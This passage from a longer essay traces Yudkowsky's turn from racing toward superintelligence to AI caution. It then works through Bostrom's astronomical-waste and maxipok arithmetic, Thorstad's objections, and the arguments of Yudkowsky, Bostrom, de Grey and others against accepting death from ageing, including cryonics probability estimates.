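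He thought delay would leave a later generation with the same choice, after many people alive at the time had died of old age. He also thought governments would need coercion to hold the technology back for long, and that this would drive research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, which he opposed banning even though he expected it to cause a short, worldwide war. Some transhumanists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, and he argued that if each side tried to ban the other's technology, both would lose, because politicians who regulated one would soon regulate the other. He also objected on ethical grounds. Bad means often fail to bring about the good ends that people use them for, so he thought people could not trust themselves to suppress a technology for the greater good. Like More before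 him, Yudkowsky rejected coercion for the good of the whole, but he defended this restriction as a safeguard against human error.

His claim that waiting would achieve nothing depended heavily on his expectation that a superintelligence would be good. If every superintelligence works out what is right, its designers have little to prepare, and the main effect of delay is that more people die. But if its behaviour depends on how they build it, they can use the extra time to learn how to build it safely.

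### Founding the Singularity Institute

An email list for Singularitarians started in March 1999. According to its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, members were to pool their time, brains, influence and money for "the common goal of reaching the Singularity". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an institution to reach it. He planned to start an AI industry through open-source software, which anyone could use and improve. His email announcing the plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon.

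The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000 to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Yudkowsky then noted in his plan that much of it was obsolete, since the institute did not intend to use open-source methods and might not need an AI industry.

In May 2000 Yudkowsky released *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a document on how to build an AI that could improve itself. He was very confident at the time, writing that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). The institute later had a quite different aim, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). In such an explosion, machines repeatedly make themselves smarter and leave human intelligence far behind.

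### What he gave up, and when

Yudkowsky changed his mind in two steps. By April 2001 he was no longer sure that a superintelligence would be kind. In the revised principles he recalled once being certain that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical and that its ethics would amount to kindness and love. He now called the first claim "probably true" and the second "unknown". He also accepted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up into spare atoms.

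He had begun working on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building an AI that would be good for humanity. His approach relied on giving the AI at least as much philosophical ability as humans have, so that it could correct its makers' moral mistakes. He therefore still trusted intelligence to find the right answer.

Despite these doubts, Yudkowsky still wrote in the same revised text that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible". In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he marked "relinquishment", the proposal to give up dangerous technologies, with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

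Yudkowsky (2008) dated the second step to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay he wrote almost six years later. He recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would actually have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He credited this to an insight into optimisation, the process of searching possibilities for those that best meet some criterion. Only a tiny fraction of possible AI designs would turn out well, so someone who builds an AI without understanding the problem will almost certainly build one that turns out badly.

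The evidence for the date of this second step is mostly Yudkowsky's own recollection. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, which fits the date but also comes from him. A commenter on the 2008 essay quoted a post of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if someone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky had written this before or after changing his mind. Yudkowsky also remembered that in 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but had not stopped, and the revised principles confirm that in April 2001 he was discussing the problem while still calling for speed.

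In 2008 Yudkowsky gave several reasons why the mistake had lasted so long. One was that other researchers would think less of him if he admitted he was not ready to write code. The main one was that he had never felt that the future could really fail. He knew he could die in a car crash and always wore a seat belt, but he had grown up believing that the Singularity could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach it. He wrote that he understood only in 2002 that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

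Yudkowsky's *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008) adds another reason, which is that his refusal as a young man to define intelligence had let him reason sloppily. He had refused because he had seen other researchers adopt a poor definition, build a program that met it, and announce that they had created intelligence. He knew only that he wanted something powerful enough to build nanotechnology. He still thought he had been right not to invent a definition before he knew enough, and believed that his refusal had led him to study the problem for a long time before he proposed any systematic account of it.

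In the principles, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is the essence of morality, called this statement rather vague, and said that every way of making it more concrete missed the point. He was using "intelligence" to mean both the ability to achieve difficult things and good judgement about what is worth achieving, although a mind could have a great deal of that ability and no such judgement.

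### The case for speed after 2002

Many AI researchers were not persuaded. When Yudkowsky raised safety with them, they often answered that if careful projects slowed down, careless ones would finish first. He admitted that he used to say the same. He thought they feared losing to a rival but did not really believe that their own mistake could kill six billion people.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended moving quickly in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that reaching the goal sooner is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a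 good outcome.

That reply is too quick. Suppose a careless rival will certainly build an AI next year, with a 90% chance of killing everyone, and a more careful group could build one first, with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The careful group does not know that its plan will work, but everyone is safer if it goes ahead. Yudkowsky answered that even the best project available can kill everyone. This is true, but it does not show that the careful group should stand aside. The case for going ahead is much weaker if the rivals are nowhere near success, or if the groups can agree to wait.

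Ben Goertzel, who had criticised the Extropians' libertarianism, was also still planning for powerful AI. His *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) discussed general AI alongside "alternative dangers" and included a chapter on creating an AI that would respect people's volition. That year Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Both men still wanted someone to build a superintelligence eventually.

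### The same deaths, counted differently

The badness of death can be a reason either to hurry AI or to delay it. Suppose six billion people are alive, 55 million of them die each year, and a successful superintelligence would save everyone who is left. If it is certain to be good, 550 million people would die unnecessarily during a ten-year delay. Now suppose that building it immediately carries a one in two chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would cut this to one in four. Building now would save three billion people on average. Waiting would save about 4.1 billion on average, because 5.45 billion would still be alive and would have a three in four chance of being saved. The figures are invented and leave out births, but they show that someone who cares only about preventing the deaths of people now alive can still have good reason to wait.

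Yudkowsky's retrospective essays give no sign that he had come to care less about death. In January 2002, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, he was still working on how people could enjoy an unlimited future. He asked whether a mind that could inspect every detail of its own workings would inevitably get bored, and suggested that it could redesign itself so that those details did not feel repetitive. He wrote this before the change he dated to late 2002, so it cannot show his later views. The 2008 essay is better evidence, because it describes the consequence of a mistake as "six billion bodies falling". He no longer suggested, as he had in the principles, that humanity might accept extermination if something better took its place. If anything, he now opposed those deaths more firmly, because his opposition did not depend on what a superintelligence might discover about morality.

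Yudkowsky did not calculate how much delay would be worthwhile. He later wrote that the only thing that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. This standard is stricter than comparing expected deaths, since someone who needs certainty might wait for decades while 55 million people die each year. He defended it on the grounds that someone who does not understand how an AI would behave cannot estimate the danger, and so cannot reliably compare it with the deaths that would occur during a delay. That is a good reason to stop and learn more, but it does not settle how much risk to accept once the danger is better understood.

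## The utilitarian argument for safety over speed, 2002 to 2013

When Yudkowsky turned to caution, he did not say how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify. Bostrom worked out an answer for utilitarians at almost the same time, using a term he had recently defined. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophe that killed no one could fit this definition if it left humanity permanently unable to develop, but a war that killed a billion people would not fit it if civilisation later recovered.

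### The lives that delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that stars are shining on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. If humanity delays settling other star systems by a year, the good that people could have had in that year is therefore permanently lost.

He limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Humans might be able to settle a much larger region, but the larger the region, the more likely it is that some other civilisation will reach part of it first. In a blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) recommended the paper and thought readers might overestimate this problem if they had not carefully considered the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens.

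Bostrom assumed that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. This gives 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives. Bostrom rounded this up to 10²⁹, which is about three times too high, and later wrote "more than" 10²⁹. The error doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the number be huge.

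This estimate assumes that simulated people would have experiences. For readers who doubt that, Bostrom supposed instead that ten billion biological humans could live around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, which he described as over ten trillion. At that rate, a delay of about a five-thousandth of a second would mean six billion fewer lives, the number of people alive in 2003.

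So far, this argument seems to favor speed. An invention that brought space settlement forward by one second would add more good lives than any ordinary charity could hope to save. Bostrom pointed out that non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty will reach the same conclusion if they add up these goods across people and give future goods the same weight as present ones.

### Why a little safety outweighs a long delay

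Bostrom argued that hurrying is a mistake because humanity might never settle space at all. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

Let p be the probability that humanity eventually settles the supercluster, T the number of years for which it could then live there, and v the value of each year. The expected value of the future is p × v × T. A safety measure that delays settlement by d years and raises the probability by one percentage point changes this to (p + 0.01) × v × (T − d). The two are equal when

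d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years, so one billion is a conservative value for T. The measure is worth a delay of exactly ten million years if p starts at 0.99, in which case it makes success certain, and 19.6 million years if p starts at 0.5. Bostrom's figure is therefore correct, and on his assumptions it is a low estimate.

Because the value of each year, v, no longer appears in the formula, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people or 10²³, or on whether simulated people have experiences. It still depends on how long the future could last and on two further assumptions.

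Bostrom's argument assumes that later years count as much as earlier ones. He said that his view of the waste could survive some discounting of the future, and his claim that the loss is enormous does survive it. But at a discount rate of one per cent a year, each year of delay removes about one per cent of the future's value, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of only one or two years. He also assumed that nothing goes wrong during the delay. If every century of waiting carried even a small risk of extinction, humanity would almost certainly not survive a delay of ten million years.

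Bostrom slightly overstated his result when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. A year's delay loses one billionth of a future that lasts a billion years, so a precaution that takes a year has to reduce the risk by about one part in a billion to be worthwhile. This overstatement hardly matters in practice. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. He was describing what utilitarianism implies, and did not argue in the paper that it is true.

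### When only existing people count

Bostrom then considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to past and present people, and the absence of 10³⁸ further people is no loss. He added that people not yet born make almost no difference to the calculation, because any decision large enough to affect the distant future also affects which sperm fertilises which egg. Two policies will therefore produce different sets of people, and nobody in either set would have been better off under the other policy.

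What such a utilitarian should do depends on how long people now alive can expect to live. If none of them will live long enough to benefit much from space colonization, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in all. Bostrom compared this loss with the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that existential risk would be a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and that a person should direct her efforts wherever she could do most good.

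But some people now alive might survive much longer, if a superintelligence arrived in their lifetime or if medicine learned to reverse ageing. Bostrom thought nobody should put the chance of this below about one per cent, because forecasts of technology have such a poor record. He imagined these people living perhaps billions of subjective years. A one per cent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years on average, 250,000 times the 40 years that each person would otherwise lose.

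That comparison assumes the later years are as valuable as the earlier ones. Bostrom noted that this might be doubted because Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. He replied that future technology might turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, such as by expanding people's minds, and that it was not clear that the benefits must fall off sharply.

If people alive today could live to benefit from the technology, they have far more to lose both from extinction and from dying before it arrives. Bostrom therefore concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should "emphasize speed of technological development", because only rapid progress could keep existing people alive long enough. Where speed and safety conflict, he wrote, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk that people die of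 old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that destroys the species.

Bostrom did not say in 2003 where the balance lies, but he returned to the question in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. By a rough calculation, if the aim is to get as many existing people as possible to the new technology and success is already likely, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points, because about 0.9 per cent of people died each year. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

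### Maxipok and the millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom developed the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he returned to maxipok, a rule he had first proposed in 2002. Under maxipok, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, and only for actions taken out of impersonal concern. This is milder than his 2003 conclusion that standard utilitarians should devote all their efforts to reducing existential risk.

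One problem with maxipok is that it treats all OK outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether people who care about the far future should focus solely on existential risk. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that, if it does, the future will on average be half as good as the best possible. Raising that chance by five percentage points adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the best future's value. Raising the average value of those futures from 50% to 55% of the best adds more, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A defender of maxipok can answer that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already includes futures far below humanity's potential, but it doesn't cover the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one.

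In the 2013 paper Bostrom also showed that his conclusion did not require space settlement. He imagined a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸).

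### The origin of longtermism

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, grew largely out of these arguments, but its central idea is older. In 1984 Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war would kill about one per cent more people, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse. One of the main reasons philosophers have given for agreeing with him is the number of people who would never live.

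Bostrom estimated how many people that might be and drew a conclusion about what utilitarians should work on. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill (2021) compared work on existential risk with ordinary charity. They estimated that early programmes to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved, counting future lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with malaria bed nets at about $5,000.

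Longtermists also changed the meaning of Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste", which he had used for the value lost by settling space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the idea in support of longtermism usually mean the value lost by never settling space, or by settling it badly.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives, a utilitarian should prefer it to saving a million people for certain. With 10³⁸ lives at stake, even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of saving them would be better than saving ten million people for certain. Critics call this willingness to stake everything on remote possibilities fanaticism. Nobody can tell whether a one-in-10³⁰ chance is real, so a utilitarian who reasons this way could neglect people in obvious need because of a guess. Yudkowsky later called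 an extreme form of the problem Pascal's mugging.

The simplest remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a million people could each reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. Together they would reduce it by one percentage point, which almost everyone would think worth doing. But if each of them ignores such a small probability, nobody acts. Someone who works on existential risk can therefore defend a tiny individual contribution as a share of a much larger effort. This defence requires evidence that the larger effort would succeed, so it does not help someone who merely guesses that an action has one chance in 10³⁰ of saving the future.

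The objection has much less force against Bostrom's preference for safety over speed. Someone choosing between a bed net and research on extinction must compare a likely benefit to a few people with an unlikely benefit to a vast number. The choice between speed and safety involves the same vast future on both sides, which is why v dropped out of the formula. A person who refuses to gamble on tiny probabilities can still think reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth waiting ten years.

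### Danger that lasts for centuries

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives assumes that, if humanity avoids catastrophe now, it will last the full billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad asked what happens if later centuries are dangerous too.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. This is close to some well-known estimates for the present century. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. The chance of surviving one century is then 0.8, two centuries 0.64, and three centuries 0.512. The sum of these chances over all future centuries is 4. If a billion people live in each century, the expected number of future lives is 4 billion, and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is too high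 by a factor of more than two million.

This changes the value of reducing the risk in the present century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future, including this century, is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 centuries, or 5 billion lives at a billion lives per century. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is therefore worth 50 lives. The table applies the same calculation to other levels of risk.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected future after surviving this century (counting this century) | Value of reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
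|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 50 lives |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 lives |
| None for a billion years | 10 million centuries | 100 million lives |

The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's claim about delay. If the risk is 20% in every century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of five centuries, or five years of human existence, whereas on Bostrom's assumptions it was worth ten million years. Thorstad had already argued in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk matters less if the risk is high in every century, contrary to what people usually assume. Humanity gains less by surviving this century if something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

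Thorstad also argued that Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about 1.8 in a million, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. (Thorstad printed 1.6, but solving his equation gives 1.8.) People alive today can affect the next century or two but have little control over dangers a million centuries away.

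A defender of Bostrom might reply that later centuries will be worth more than ours because more people will be alive and their lives will be better. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tested this by supposing that people reduce the present century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If every century has the same value, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, it is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 centuries. Even with this last kind of growth, the reduction is enormously valuable only when the risk is low. At 0.2% a century, reducing the present century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century.

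Growth could be much faster if people settled the galaxy. Using an estimate that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ lives in each century, Thorstad calculated that humanity could still expect 4 × 10²⁵ lives at a 20% risk of extinction per century. This assumes that the galaxy is full from the beginning, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross it, and the chance of surviving that long at a 20% risk is about 10⁻⁹⁷. Thorstad also considered Christian Tarsney's model, in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health only if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers pause for a thousand years at each star, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

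The best reply, as Thorstad accepts, is that the danger may not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control it become much safer. Bostrom's argument would largely hold if the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one. Humanity could then expect a future of about a million centuries, and reducing the present risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth about ten million lives.

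There is some reason to expect such a fall, since a single disaster is less likely to kill everyone once people live around many stars. But the risk would have to become extremely low and stay low for an extremely long time, while people kept inventing things. Even if it fell from 20% to 0.1%, which would be a remarkable achievement, the same reduction would then be worth only 10,000 lives. Thorstad thinks the evidence for the time of perils is weak.

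Speed also matters more under this reply than in Bostrom's original argument. If humanity will be safe only once it has certain technologies, waiting for them prolongs the danger. At a 20% risk each century, five years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, so a precaution that removed one point but postponed safety by five years would leave the total risk about the same. A total utilitarian who accepts the time of perils should want to delay technologies that create danger and hurry those that end it, though this is hard to do if the same technology might do both.

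Thorstad also questioned whether a billion people would keep living on Earth for a billion years. Fertility is falling in most of the world. In one projection, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, it settles at 1.66 births per woman, in which case only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save at most 300 lives, even if humanity faced no other danger. But nobody can predict birth rates over thousands of years with much confidence, and the projection does not cover the simulated people on whom Bostrom's largest estimate depends.

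### If creating people has no value

Thorstad's calculations concern how many people will live. Some philosophers hold that the number doesn't matter, because adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, called neutrality, it is no worse if 10³⁸ happy people never exist than if one never does. Thorstad thinks neutrality may succeed as an objection even if the numbers are astronomical, whereas many other objections would be stronger if the numbers were smaller.

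Like the person-affecting views that Lewis criticised, neutrality can produce circular rankings. It also makes it hard to explain why creating miserable people is wrong. Most people think it would be bad to create a child who would suffer terribly throughout a short life. If such lives count against an outcome and happy lives count for nothing, any large future that contains some miserable people will seem bad, however many others flourish. Extinction would then look like an improvement, unless its harm to people now living outweighed the misery it prevented.

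Another reply appeals to uncertainty. Someone who is 90% confident in neutrality still gives a 10% chance to the view that happy lives add value. If she weighs the two views by their probabilities, Bostrom's hundred million lives count as ten million, which is still more than almost anything else she could achieve. But she is then acting on a theory she thinks is probably false because it involves the largest numbers, which is the same fanaticism applied to moral theories.

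In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom did not defend the claim that creating people has value. Someone who rejects that claim is left with his conclusion that person-affecting utilitarians have to balance speed against safety.

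## The case against accepting death, 2004 to 2026

In his calculations about delay, Bostrom assumes that people who die of old age lose something valuable. Most people agree that the young lose a great deal by dying, but many doubt that the old do. Between 2004 and 2008, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and de Grey each tried to remove this doubt.

### Yudkowsky on his brother's death

Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged 19. In an email to three transhumanist mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2004) refused every consolation and wrote that nothing was left of Yehuda. His family was religious, and he thought their belief in a benevolent God added confusion to their grief. He also criticized most atheists, who he thought made excuses for death that were even harder to defend than religious ones.

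He then considered deaths worldwide. By his figures, 1.8 people die every second, so the attack on the World Trade Center killed about as many people as die in an ordinary half hour, and all the cryonics organisations together had preserved about as many as die in a minute. He thought people fail to feel this scale because they grieve for a few days and then move on. His grandmother had lost people before and knew how to cope, and he could not understand why she wasn't fighting death as hard as she could.

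Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to the Singularity Institute in Yehuda's memory, and suggested de Grey's Methuselah Foundation to readers who objected to the institute. When Michael Wilson heard of the death, he said "We shall have to work faster", and Yudkowsky asked for only that kind of condolence. He had become cautious about AI two years earlier, but he clearly still felt that more people would die the longer the work took.

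Yudkowsky's anger is easy to share because Yehuda was 19. Few of the people he criticised would have called that death acceptable, so the email does little to settle whether death at 95 is also an evil. It also doesn't show that people who accept death are deceiving themselves. One religious reader, who had worked with the dying and attended 122 deaths, replied that his faith had not blinded him to the reality of loss.

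### No exception for old age

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that transhumanism is ordinary humanism without a special case for the old. We should save a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line and cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating disease, on the obvious principle that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad. By the same principle, he argued, if technology could save a 95-year-old from dying of old age or restore a 120-year-old to full vigour, we should use it. Anyone who disagrees has to say at what age life stops being good, and why. Yudkowsky thought the principle held for a healthy life of any length.

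Yudkowsky's demand for an exact age is weaker than it looks, because a boundary can be real without being sharp, like the one between evening and night. A critic can also avoid mentioning age by holding that life is good for a person only while its pleasures and projects outweigh its burdens. On that view, it may be wrong to prolong the life of a 95-year-old in constant pain. But Yudkowsky was describing a 95-year-old in good health, and by the critic's standard, she should be saved.

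He added that you don't have to ask anyone's age, which is true only if you can save everyone. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients, aged six and 95. With present medicine, the six-year-old can expect perhaps 75 more years and the 95-year-old perhaps three, so a utilitarian doctor would certainly ask their ages. If ageing were curable, both patients might expect centuries, and the doctor would learn very little from their ages.

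Yudkowsky also put these ideas into a popular online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman singled out chapter 45, where Harry destroys a Dementor, a soul-eating creature he has come to see as death itself.

### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) tells of a kingdom that has to feed ten thousand people to a dragon every evening. The victims are always elders. Nobody can hurt the dragon, so people learn to live with it, and over the centuries its appetite grows to a hundred thousand a day. Eventually scientists find a material that can pierce its scales. After a public hearing, the king pays for a missile, which kills the dragon twelve years later. Bostrom explains much of the allegory in a commentary at the end.

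| In the fable | In the real world |
|---|---|
| The dragon | Ageing |
| The railway, clerks and dragon experts, which take up a seventh of the economy | Health care and research on individual diseases (the United States was spending about a seventh of its GDP on health care) |
| The tiger and rattlesnakes that the king rushes off to fight | Dangers that kill far fewer people but get more attention |
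| Advisors who worry about jobs and social order | People who treat the social good as separate from the good of the people in society |
| The king's advisor on morality | Writers such as the bioethicist Leon Kass |
| The material that pierces a dragon scale | The experiment that would convince most scientists that ageing is treatable |
| The boy who wants his grandmother back | The plain truth that ageing destroys people |

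The argument's first premise is that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon. The second is that our situation with ageing is closely analogous to theirs. Hardly anyone will deny the first, so the dispute is about the analogy. The elders in the fable are as vigorous as the young, whereas real old people are often ill. Bostrom answered that he wanted to extend healthy life, and that adding years of sickness would be pointless. He was less thorough about what happens after the dragon dies. He mentioned overpopulation and the need to find new ways of living, but left the people in the fable to work out solutions.

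Bostrom estimated that ageing kills about 70 people a minute. That is roughly 100,000 a day, the same as the dragon's final tribute, and 37 million a year, which was more than the population of Canada. He concluded that it matters whether a cure arrives in 24 years or 25, and that stories encouraging people to accept death have become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action".

But the king accepts a short delay before the launch to make success more likely. A week before the planned date, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Launching early would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, in which the dragon would eat 146 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a week of further checks reduces the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. Afterwards he regrets only that the project started so late, which is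 the delay Bostrom was attacking.

### The pro-aging trance

De Grey tried to explain why intelligent people defend ageing. In *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007), he argued that people who expect a terrible fate and can do nothing about it naturally persuade themselves that it is for the best. He called this the "pro-aging trance". In *Combating the Tithonus Error* (2008), he added that the trance used to be rational because it let people get on with their lives. He thought it had become harmful once scientists could see a way to defeat ageing, because it weakened the demand for research.

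Aubrey de Grey argued that the practical way to make people live much longer is to keep them healthy, because frail people die easily. Many people assume instead that life extension would turn out as it did for Tithonus in the Greek myth, who grew more and more decrepit because his lover asked Zeus to make him immortal but forgot to ask for eternal youth. De Grey reported that no laboratory experiment that had greatly lengthened animals' lives had also lengthened the period of frailty at the end.

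The physician Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in 2014 that he hoped to die at 75 because people's minds and bodies decline so much after that age. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) replies with research into the biology of ageing, including the discovery that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Emanuel's argument assumes that people will continue to decline this way, so it gives no reason to oppose treatments that would prevent the decline.

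De Grey also accused his opponents of refusing to consider whether defeating ageing is possible because it would be undesirable, and refusing to consider whether it is desirable because it is impossible. This is a fair complaint about anyone who does both, but someone who has examined the two questions separately can reasonably answer no to each.

Some critics call the wish for a longer life selfish. De Grey replied that good deeds done for bad reasons are still good deeds. By the same principle, an argument for accepting death can be good even if fear prompted it.

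He defended the urgency of the work by arguing that the interval between an act and its effect is morally irrelevant, since courts punish a murderer equally whether he uses a gun or a booby trap that goes off much later. If so, a life saved in thirty years counts as much as one saved today. But whether money spent on ageing would save more lives than money spent on malaria also depends on how likely the research is to succeed. Some scientists still think ageing gets far too little money. The 2026 review *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* estimates that more than 99% of research support from the US National Institutes of Health goes to work on one disease at a time.

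### Cryonics as a test of the belief

People who think death is a great harm at any age can already act on that belief by signing up for cryonics. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that most customers pay through life insurance, and wrote that he knew more people who planned to sign up soon than people who had. The economist Robin Hanson, who then shared the Overcoming Bias blog with him, agreed with him about cryonics. In *We Agree* (2008), Hanson conceded that freezing may do more damage than whatever was killing the patient. He put his hopes in brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. A damaged brain would be good enough for this if the information in it survived.

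Hanson's way of estimating the odds resembles the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could communicate with. According to Econlib, where the economist Bryan Caplan described a conversation with him after lunch, Hanson multiplied a series of factors to find how many years of life a person can expect to gain by signing up. In general, signing up is worthwhile if

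p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × V > C,

where each p is the chance that one necessary step succeeds, V is the value of being revived and C is the cost. Kaufman used the same method in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*. The steps are not independent, since a cryonics company will hardly survive the collapse of society. He therefore estimated the chance of each failure on the assumption that none of the earlier ones had happened, which makes it legitimate to multiply.

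Small differences in the probability of each step can make a large difference to the overall probability. If ten things have to go right and each has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 35%. At 70% each, it is below 3%. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman compared his answers with those of five other people and found that he differed from them most about whether present methods preserve everything that matters in the brain. The last column below removes that step from each person's estimate.

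| Person | Chance that present methods preserve too little | Overall chance of success | Chance of success if preservation were certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Jim | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Mick | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Julia | 60% | 1 in 23 | 11% |
| Ben | 33% | 1 in 44 | 3.4% |
| Jeff (Kaufman) | 95% | 1 in 1,500 | 1.3% |

Kelly's overall estimate is nearly a thousand times Kaufman's. Even if they agreed that preservation works, her estimate would be about fifty times his, so they also disagree about much of what has to happen afterwards.

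The value of revival matters just as much. Suppose a woman values a year of life at $100,000, expects to live indefinitely once revived, and gives each year after revival 2% less weight than the one before. Revival is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million to her. If cryonics costs her $100,000, she should sign up if the chance of success is above 2%, so she would sign up on Ben's estimate but not on Kaufman's. If she instead starts discounting today and expects to wait 150 years, revival is worth only about $256,000 to her now, and she needs a 39% chance. If she counts every year equally but expects only ten more years of life, she needs a 10% chance. Kaufman thought that thousands of very good years were much less likely than revival itself.

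Someone considering cryonics also has to decide whether an emulation of her brain would be her. Caplan thought a 5% chance of ten more healthy years would make Hanson right to sign up over his wife's objections (Econlib, 2010). But he thought cryonics would be an undue burden on the family if it offered a 5% chance of a mere computer simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson himself. A one-in-a-million chance of ten more years adds about five minutes of expected life.

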